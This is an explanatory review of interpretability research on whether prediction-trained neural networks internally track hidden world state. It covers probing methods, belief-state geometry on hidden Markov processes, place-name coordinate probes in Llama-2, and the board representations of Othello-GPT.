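# Do Models Trained Only to Predict Learn to Track Hidden World State?

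## What it means for a predictor to track hidden state

Most large AI systems start out as predictors. Before developers teach a chatbot to answer questions, they train a neural network only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Video models and many vision models begin in much the same way. This training includes no labels for the people, objects or places behind the data. Researchers have nevertheless found numbers inside some of these networks that work like a record of facts the input never states. They disagree about how common such records are and how much the networks rely on them.

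Suppose a ball in a video rolls behind a sofa. For a second or two no pixel shows the ball, but its position and speed still determine whether and when it comes out the other side. The *hidden world state* consists of facts like these about the process behind the data, which are not explicit in the input but affect what comes next. A network tracks the ball if something inside it encodes the ball's position and speed, in any form, while the ball is out of sight.

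A *prediction objective* is a training goal that scores only predictions of missing or future input. In next-token prediction, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In next-frame prediction, the network receives a video up to some moment and predicts the following frame. In masked prediction, the training program blanks out part of the input, such as a few words or a block of a video, and the network predicts the missing part from what surrounds it.

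In masked prediction on images and video, the model can be trained to predict either the missing pixels or learned features, a shorter list of numbers that a second network computes from the missing part. A model that predicts pixels is penalised for errors in the carpet's texture as well as errors about the ball. Predicting features removes the penalty for errors about anything the second network leaves out, which could in principle include the ball.

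A language model trained only in this way is a *base model*. Developers usually then add post-training on instructions, preferences or rewards. Base models give cleaner evidence because post-training is not purely prediction of collected data.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's smallest Llama-2 language model). The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers that each read it and add to it, and this running vector is called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the streams at earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The last layer's output sets the probabilities for the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to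 Language Models, Part II*, liken each stream to an addressable memory because different heads read from and write to different parts of it.

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. If a network tracks the ball, its activations have to differ depending on whether the ball is behind the left or right end of the sofa. But they need not contain a compact summary of the past, because attention lets a transformer go back to the whole input at every step and work out a fact again when it matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that next-token training alone does not guarantee that the final layer's output contains a belief state, which is a summary of the past that is enough to predict the future.

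### Why prediction might reward tracking, and why it might not

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the broadest version of the optimistic case. He argues that a network that learns to predict text well is learning a world model, because "this text is actually a projection of the world" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*).

Suppose that in half of all video clips a ball has rolled behind a sofa and will come out, and that in the other half there was never a ball. Just before the ball is due, the frame shows the same bare sofa in both cases. A predictor that used only this frame could do no better than give the ball a one-half chance of appearing, for a loss of one bit per clip. Tracking the ball would reduce that loss to zero, so training pushes the network towards tracking it. Now suppose that only one ball in a hundred ever comes out. Tracking then reduces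 the loss by only about 0.005 bits per clip, 200 times less, even though a ball is behind the sofa just as often. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an optimal predictor must keep every feature of the past that changes the probabilities of the next token, and may drop the others.

The argument covers only hidden facts that change predictions, and it applies strictly to an optimal predictor. It also leaves open how a network makes its predictions. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a text set in a bar. Someone who saw only the last few words might continue the sentence with "three course menu". A statistician can describe the missing information either as a hidden context, the bar, which shifts the odds for every later word, or as a long-range dependence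 of later words on the word "bar". Both descriptions fit the text, and a network could work in either way.

The rival account builds on the second description. It holds that a network relies on many local correlations, a "bag of heuristics" that never forms one consistent picture. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that this was what generative models appeared to learn. For the ball, one heuristic might be to draw a round patch at the right edge of the sofa if one vanished at the left edge twenty frames ago, a rule that works for only one speed and one sofa. Mitchell gives a real example from image classification, in which a network learned to classify skin lesions as malignant when the photo contained a ruler, because rulers and malignant lesions tended to appear together in its training photos.

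The two accounts predict nearly the same behaviour on ordinary clips, but different behaviour when the sofa is longer or a second ball knocks the first one back. Mixtures of the two are possible and probably common.

### What people mean by "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, starts from that definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for compressed models of how the physical world changes state, and requires them to handle every kind of sensory data. Others apply it to systems that generate realistic video. *World Models* (2026), another survey, would call those "generative world simulators" and keep "predictive world models"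 for systems that forecast what follows from an action. Jacob Andreas of MIT, whose scheme Mitchell summarises, ranks models by the questions they can answer. From lowest to highest, they are a lookup table, a map, an orrery (a clockwork model of the solar system, which can be run forward), and a full simulator that can also answer "what if" questions.

For networks that nobody designed to contain a model, the most useful definition comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the input it gives rise to, and $f_1$ the first part of the network, which turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$ satisfies

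$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the ball's position. Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function reads $\varphi(w)$ straight from the input, *emergent* only if none reads it from the output, and *causal* only if it affects some aspect of what the network produces. Actions and simulation play no part in this. Below, "world model" has this inner sense: an internal representation from which a probe can recover the hidden world state and which the network uses to predict.

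### Five tests

Researchers can compare very different networks by testing five things: whether the state can be decoded, whether the decoding is more accurate than a baseline, whether intervening on the state changes predictions as expected, whether the state is coherent across histories, and whether it carries over to new tasks.

Decoding uses a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained to read a chosen variable from activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. A probe's success shows only that the information is present in a readable form. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. The right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent it.

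Decoding is especially weak evidence when the input already determines the state. A list of moves in the board game Othello determines the board position, so activations that merely copied the list would determine it too. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), points out that a powerful nonlinear probe could then compute the board itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model has a world model. This is why researchers prefer linear probes, but even those can mislead. If the input lists a ball's position at each moment, its speed is the last position minus the one before, and a linear probe could compute that from the raw input without any network.

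The floor test deals with this by comparing the probe's score with a *floor*, which is how well a researcher can predict the variable from simple features of the input, without the model. The *headroom* is the gap between the floor and the best score that the full input allows, and only a score in that gap shows that the model adds something. A richer set of features may raise the floor. An untrained network can also serve as a floor. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a probe for the latitude of Manhattan intersections scored 0.99 on the trained model and 0.53 on an untrained one of the same design. Beating either floor doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

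Testing whether a network uses the state it encodes requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the activations to encode a different world state and check whether the predictions change to match. In a common version, activation patching, researchers store the activations from a run on "The capital of France is" and copy some of them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the answer switches from Berlin to Paris, the network uses the information in those activations. The predictions must change in the specific way the new state implies, since almost any damage to a network makes its predictions worse. Even a successful intervention does not show that the network has no other way to reach the same answer.

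*Coherence* means treating two histories alike when they lead to the same world state, and differently when they do not. A ball that rolled in from the left and stopped behind the middle of the sofa has the same future as one that rolled in from the right and stopped there. Researchers can often test for coherence from predictions alone, which is easy, but passing such a test reveals little about the inside of the network. Li and colleagues note that a lookup table could predict noughts and crosses perfectly, but few people would call the table a model of the game. Failing the test is more informative because it rules out a single consistent state behind the predictions, though the model may still track some of the state or track it locally.

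Finally, transfer means training the network a little further on a new task that depends on the same hidden state, such as predicting which object the ball will hit. If the network already represents position and speed, it should need few examples. Transfer is the closest of the five to what people hope for from a world model, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the network may fail due to a problem with the extra training or succeed by using surface features that the two tasks share.

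### The floor at work: where places are

One of the best-known claims about world models in language models is that they represent geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2 base models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes scored 0.91 on places they had not seen, but only 0.36 on places within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

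Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed a floor for these scores from spelling alone. The features were counts of two- to four-letter strings in each name. Spelling gives away a good deal, because the dataset contains names such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and New York names often include a borough or a number. Garg then expresses a probe's score as the share of the headroom it recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

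For world places, the floor is 0.61. Nobody can estimate the ceiling, because placing a city from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data do not supply, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. The share is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. For New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the share is (0.36 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 4%. The floor's 95% confidence interval, 0.29 to 0.37, includes the probe's score of 0.36, so the New York result gives almost no evidence about whether the model has a map of the city. These percentages are approximate, because setting the ceiling to 1 can only understate the model's share, while a better readout from spelling would raise the floor and lower the share.

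*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that record which other words each word tends to occur with. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gives an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reach 0.79, against about 0.90 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on the same places. With the article vectors as the floor, Llama-2 recovers about half of the headroom by Garg's formula, compared with 70% for the spelling floor. But the article vectors are a generous floor. They come with each place already identified, while the language model has to work that out from the name, and they are themselves a product of training on text.

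*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that if how often two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places, simple word-vector models will learn vectors from which a linear probe can read coordinates. The same holds for dates. This weakens the contrast between "mere statistics" and "a model of the world", because the statistics follow this pattern only because the places have locations. It also means that a readable map is not evidence of elaborate computation.

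The map is also coarse. Gurnee and Tegmark had warned that a probe could add up simple "is in country X" features and supply the geometry of the countries itself. Barenholtz found that simply predicting the average coordinates of each place's country scores 0.96 or better, higher than Llama-2. Within countries, the smaller Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35. Some finer information does exist, though it contributes little to the headline score. After Barenholtz removed everything predictable from the country, a new probe on what remained ordered places within countries at a correlation of about 0.55. When Barenholtz kept a whole continent out of the probe's training data, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average.

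Evidence that the models use these coordinates is weaker. For time, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single neuron in the smaller Llama-2 at various values, which shifted the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. For space, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who pushed activations away from a city's correct latitude and longitude. The models became much worse at naming the city's country, which shows that the edited directions affect the answer. To pass the intervention test fully, an edit that moves Paris's coordinates to Japan would also have to make the models more likely to answer "Japan".

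## Simple random processes: networks that compute beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers can calculate the best score that the input allows if they generate the training data themselves, from a random process simple enough that they know what an ideal predictor would infer from any input. Nobody could do this calculation for place names.

The usual choice is a *hidden Markov model*, a random process with a few hidden states. At each step the process emits a token and then either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The training data contain the tokens but not the states.

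Suppose a process has two states, A and B, and emits the letters H and T. State A emits H with probability 0.8, and state B emits it with probability 0.2. After each letter, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9. Before any letter arrives, each state has probability 0.5. If the first letter is H, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from state A:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

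The process may have switched since then, so the probability that the next state is A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the second letter is also H, repeating the same two steps from 0.74 instead of 0.5 gives about 0.835. The probability that the next letter is H rises from 0.5 to 0.64 after the first H and to 0.70 after the second.

The number 0.835 is the belief state after HH. Nothing else about the history helps to predict any later letter. A simple count of the letters would not be enough, because HT gives 0.43 and TH gives 0.57. The later letter is stronger evidence, since the process has had less time to switch. With more states, the belief state is a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one per state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the table of probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. After token $x$ the new belief is

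$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in a transformer trained on letters from a process called Mess3. Mess3 has three states, each with its own letter. At each step, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its current state's letter with probability 0.85.

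A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point towards that letter's corner. All the beliefs that can follow an A lie in one region. This region is a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set, because it comes from applying the same update to every possible earlier belief. It contains three smaller copies, one for each letter that could have come before the A, and each of those contains three more, and so on without end, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal.

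The transformer had four layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide, and it took at most ten letters as input. After training it to predict the next letter, Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input and recorded the final residual stream at each position. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that best matched the three true probabilities. These sums, plotted in the triangle, reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

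A regression on 64 numbers is flexible enough that it might produce the desired shape even from unrelated data. Shai and colleagues tested this by shuffling the beliefs, pairing each input with another input's belief, and the regression then put all the points at the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs still reproduced the fractal on the remaining 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training as the loss fell, so it does not come from the architecture alone. These controls rule out an artefact of the regression, but they don't include a baseline computed from the input letters alone, which matters because the coarsest parts of the fractal depend only on the last letter or two.

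### Distinctions that matter only later

In Mess3, any two different beliefs also give different odds for the next letter, so a network that had learned only those odds would show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit helps determine the third.

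An ideal predictor of RRXOR moves among 36 belief states, because it also has to work out where each group begins. Many of these states give the same odds for the next bit, but the network's activations still distinguished them. Distances between the beliefs read from the activations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and distances between next-bit odds with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. Shai and colleagues explain this by noting that training also scores later predictions, which are less accurate if the network has already lost the distinction.

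However, the regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, and worked only on the activations of all layers joined into one vector. That vector has at least 256 entries, while the process can produce fewer than 1,300 different strings of up to ten bits, so the regression has much more freedom to fit the data than it had with Mess3. Shai and colleagues report the shuffling and held-out controls only for Mess3. For RRXOR, they do report that the fit improved as the loss fell, which is hard to explain as an artefact. The result is fair evidence that the network keeps these distinctions somewhere, but much weaker evidence that it keeps them in a single record.

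### How attention adds up evidence

The update rule processes letters one at a time, but attention processes them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that on Mess3, attention in a one-layer transformer instead adds a separate correction for each earlier letter, as if that letter were the only one in the input. The correction shrinks by a constant factor with each step back, because the process may have switched hidden states since then.

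In the two-state example, this method raises the belief by 0.24 for an H just seen and by 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.19 for an H one step earlier. HH then gives 0.93, although the correct belief is 0.835, and a long run of Hs would give an impossible probability above 1. The sum therefore needs correcting, and in the trained networks the feed-forward part did this. The activations just after attention formed a fractal with a different shape from that of the true beliefs, close to the one Piotrowski and colleagues had calculated for simple sums. The activations after the feed-forward part matched the true beliefs.

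The theory also predicts that a single attention head will fail on processes that usually change state at each step. In these processes, a letter alternates between being evidence for and against a given current state with each step further into the past. One head should not be able to represent this alternation, because attention weights cannot be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that one-head networks did predict worse on such processes, and that adding a second head solved the problem.

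This makes the fractal weaker evidence, because a linear probe could compute a weighted sum of past letters from the raw input, and such a sum already makes a fractal. The network's demonstrated contribution is the correction that turns that fractal into the right one.

### Several processes, unseen cases and a continuous state

Real data depend on many hidden facts at once. A joint belief about five facts with three possible values each needs 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, which vary in 242 dimensions. If the facts are independent, five separate beliefs contain the same information in 10 dimensions, two for each fact. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, whose labels did not reveal the five parts. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held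 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135 to hold the same share. The transformer represented each process in its own nearly separate plane, and networks with four times as many dimensions available gave similar results.

The processes stop being separable if random tokens replace some of the real ones. A token that fits badly with one process is then probably random, which would make it useless as evidence about the other four too. Separate beliefs about each process cannot express this. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that size when a fifth of the tokens were random, but later expanded when there was more noise. This tendency to keep separate records matters for large models, which have no room for a joint belief about everything in a text. The experiment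 doesn't test whether networks keep distinctions that affect only later predictions, because each process's belief corresponds one-to-one with the odds for its next output.

Memorisation could explain some of these results. Only 59,049 ten-letter strings exist for Mess3, and the training run drew at least 64 million, so most of the inputs used in the analysis had already appeared in training. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, withheld some cases from training. Their data consist of groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and one for each of its two effects. Each symbol is positive or negative, and each effect matches its cause with probability $p$. When the cause comes last, a predictor has to infer it from the effects. Each effect shifts the log-odds towards a cause of the same sign by $\lambda = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$,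 so two matching effects shift them by $2\lambda$ and two conflicting effects cancel out.

Mohammadpour and Franke used three separate sets of symbols with different values of $p$. For one set, they never trained their 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, to predict a cause from both its effects. In these unseen cases, the transformers still shifted towards the correct cause when the two effects matched, but by less than $2\lambda$.

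The reason lies in how the networks count. Attention roughly averages the two symbols, and the average of two matching clues is no larger than one clue, so the count comes from the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. The stream is smaller after two symbols than after one, so the rescaling magnifies the belief more. In the unseen cases the stream shrank only about two-thirds as much as usual. When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activations along the belief direction, the odds for the cause and for the effect still to come both shifted, in close to the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. This is a stricter test than decoding, because one edit had to change two predictions in a coordinated way.

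The hidden state can also be a continuous quantity. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated six assets whose volatility, the typical size of their price moves, changes slowly and never appears in the data. Networks predicted the square of the next return from 21 past returns per asset. For year-long volatility cycles, a linear probe recovered the logarithm of the hidden volatility with an $R^2$ of 0.88 to 0.91 in transformers and 0.80 to 0.90 in simpler networks without attention. Volatility affects the size of returns but not their sign, so a weighted sum of raw returns is almost useless for estimating it, and the probe scored near zero before the transformer's first nonlinear step. A fairer baseline would be the logarithm of the average squared return over the 21 steps, which would probably score well.

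The networks sometimes encoded more information than they used. In transformers trained on squared error, the output layer's readout matched the volatility with an $R^2$ of 0.75, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.88.

### Looking back instead of summarising

In RRXOR, a transformer need not carry the first bit of a group forward, because it can use attention to retrieve that bit when predicting the third. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that next-token training does not guarantee a belief state in the final layer's output. The theorem covers only that output, and other activations may contain information missing from it. This fits the RRXOR result, where the last layer had lost distinctions that the layers together retained.

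Training sometimes produces a solution of this kind. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the smallest that could handle a three-state process. Its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight letters, and extending the window beyond about six letters barely improved the match. The network worked from a window of recent letters rather than updating a belief step by step.

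*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* adds a training objective that pushes the transformer to summarize the past in one vector, which next-token prediction alone does not do. During training, a small second network takes the transformer's final vector at one position and the token that actually came next, and predicts the transformer's final vector at the following position. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. If this prediction and the next-token prediction were both perfect, one could start from a single vector, read off the odds for the next token, draw a token, compute the next vector, and repeat to the end without looking at earlier tokens. The starting vector would therefore have to be a belief state. This objective goes beyond pure token prediction because it also scores predictions of the transformer's own activations.

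The table compares ordinary training with next-latent prediction and with a simpler change, training the transformer to predict several upcoming tokens at once.

| Test | Next token only | Several tokens | Next token and next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes: same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Taxi routes: effective dimensions of the final vectors | 160 | 58 | 53 |
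| Taxi routes: valid despite random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Language model with 1.3 billion parameters: average accuracy | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Same language model: perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 |

Predicting several tokens brings most of the gain in compactness, detours and puzzles. Next-latent prediction adds a modest improvement in coherence. It was also the only method that solved close to 100% of cases at every size tested on a path-finding puzzle where ordinary next-token training fails. On ordinary text, it slightly worsened next-token prediction and barely changed accuracy, but the small network could draft tokens ahead for the transformer to check, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster.

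### From toy processes to language models

For a small random process, researchers can calculate the correct belief for every input, which they can't do for natural text. Experiments on these processes show that next-token training can produce readable beliefs and that a network can use them, but they can't show that training on text does the same. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief state for language, or even for a board game, would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A large model would have to compress it, and their theory doesn't yet predict what would be lost.

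Dai and colleagues put letters from hidden Markov models into the prompts of 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In most settings, the predictions approached the ideal as the prompt grew. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe recovered a noisy version of the fractal, and with enough dimensions it recovered the belief almost perfectly from the second layer on. Editing the belief in later layers changed the predictions to match. But when a prediction required evidence from many letters, replacing the whole residual stream at the current position in the earliest layers did not shift the prediction as intended, presumably because later layers could still get information from the other letters. Dai and colleagues also tried steering the model with the internal quantities of different practical methods, and a weighted window of recent letters, with weights estimated from the prompt, worked best.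 In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted the letters less well, the probe again scored high, but every intervention failed.

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the odds of the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random control groups passed this test. The corners of one successful group seem to stand for first, second and third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner produced the matching kind of text with a score of 0.42, the highest of any group, but one random group scored 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

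## Othello: a board reconstructed from move lists

In a list of a board game's moves, the hidden world state is the position on the board, and Othello has become the standard test case. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every trapped disc then flips to the mover's colour. A player with no such move passes.

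A game record lists only the squares where the players put their discs. Suppose D4 and E5 start black, and D5 and E4 start white. Black opens on E3, which traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5 and turns it black. White replies on F3, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between F3 and D5 and turns it white again. The record is "E3, F3". E4 doesn't appear in it, although the disc there has changed colour twice and its colour affects which moves are legal next.

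Unlike the hidden states of a random process, the Othello board can be worked out with certainty from the moves. The occupied squares are easy to identify. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it is one of the four in the centre or appears in the move list. Working out the colours is harder because it requires applying every flip in order.

### Predicting legal moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games in which both players chose at random among the legal moves. It has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, and nothing in the training data indicates that the tokens are squares or which squares are neighbours. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction divides the probability equally among the legal moves.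 Knowing which moves are legal therefore improves the model's predictions, but knowing strategy does not.

On games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and so a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%. So the network had not memorised whole games, but it could still have memorised fragments, since a game that opens on C5 soon contains the same small arrangements of discs as any other game.

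Players sometimes have to pass, and the move list doesn't mark this. The same colour then moves twice in a row, so whose turn it is can also be hidden. Garg ran the released network on new random games and found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of those just after a pass.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, against about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe can do some of the computing itself, but the trained network must have done most of it, because the probe recovered little about the board from the untrained network, even though that network also carries information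 about the moves in scrambled form.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. In each test case, they took a partial game and chose one disc to flip. They adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the probability the probe assigned to the new colour. Editing a single layer wasn't enough. In one example, the next layer restored the true colour, presumably because it could still draw on the activations at earlier moves, which the edit hadn't changed. They got the best results by repeating the edit at each of the last five layers.

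Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the edited board allowed, say, nine legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's nine most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In a further 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A stored list of familiar boards and their legal moves could not account for this result.

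The same technique shows which discs matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. The squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

### A code relative to the player

Linear probes failed to recover the board state, which was puzzling because the network used it so reliably. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had probed for the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense for the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same whichever colour is moving.

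The linear probe failed because whether a disc is black or white depends on the product of two values. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let $p$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when $m \times p = 1$ and white when $m \times p = -1$. A linear probe can only add multiples of $m$ and $p$, and no such sum gives their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded.

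With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. Editing also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at every layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector erased a disc and cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The earlier edits used a step-by-step search guided by a flexible probe, which might have found peculiar activations that happened to produce the right moves. Adding a fixed vector removes this worry because it involves no such search.

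The linear code also let researchers trace parts of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer copy the names of the played squares to later positions, and right after this step a linear probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, skipping every second position. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" vector for one such disc, the predictions shifted towards those for a board where that disc had not flipped, and the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

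The board representation doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about move 30 on, the legal moves could sometimes be read at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when Nanda and colleagues required only the squares relevant to the legal moves to be correct. They suspect the model uses a shortcut late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and it may be enough to know that a square is empty and what kind of disc surrounds it. Editing the board representation in late positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model was still using it. The board and the shortcut both seem to contribute to the same predictions.

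### How much of the board requires flips

Garg computed floors for the board from three increasingly rich sets of features, none of which involves working out flips. The richest set describes who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Always answering "empty" scores 0.46.

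| Information used | Accuracy for black / white / empty | Accuracy for mine / yours / empty |
|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Network's activations, linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Network's activations, nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white scores below the floor, so it gives no evidence that the network computes anything about flips. Garg also trained a linear probe on the activations and the placement features together, and it did no better than the placement features alone. Someone who had run only the black-and-white probe and compared its 0.74 with the 0.46 for guessing might have concluded that the network had a partial model of the board.

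With the labels "mine" and "yours", the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom. On occupied squares alone, the floor is right only 65% of the time, while the probe would be right about 97% of the time even if all its errors fell on those squares. The nonlinear probe for black and white recovers 45% of the headroom, but this probably understates what the network encodes, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. Li and colleagues trained theirs on more data and reached an error rate of 1.7%, which would mean recovering about 90% of the headroom if their test positions were comparable.

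Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested the effect of flips directly. They collected 1,000 positions in which the next move flipped exactly one disc, and for each they found another legal move that did not flip it, so the two histories differ only in the last move. The probe's log-odds for who owned the disc differed by 14 on average, enough to go from near-certainty that one player owned it to near-certainty that the other did. The probe had been trained on most of these games, but that could hardly explain such a large gap between two versions of the same game.

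So the board representation scores above the floor, provided one reads it in the network's own terms. But Garg points out that a set of features that roughly approximated flips would score higher than 0.81, and nobody has established how high a collection of rough rules could score. This matters because the network may use such rules.

### Local rules and the board

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network works out the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board. Their best guess was that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact general method.

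One of these rules operates in the first two layers. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is a sensible guess, since a move at A4 often flips the discs next to it. But if the opponent trapped discs along a different line, B4 or C4 can still be "mine", and the network takes more layers to settle on the right colours. Lin and colleagues often saw the network's record of a square swing back and forth between layers, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up.

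Other rules identify legal moves. A move is legal if a line from the empty square runs through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 of these line patterns, mostly 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found that 75% of the patterns could be identified almost perfectly by a single neuron in layers 4 to 6, or 91% under a slightly looser standard. Switching off such a neuron lowered the probability of the matching move and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, similar neurons instead held down the probability of legal moves, perhaps to even it out across them.

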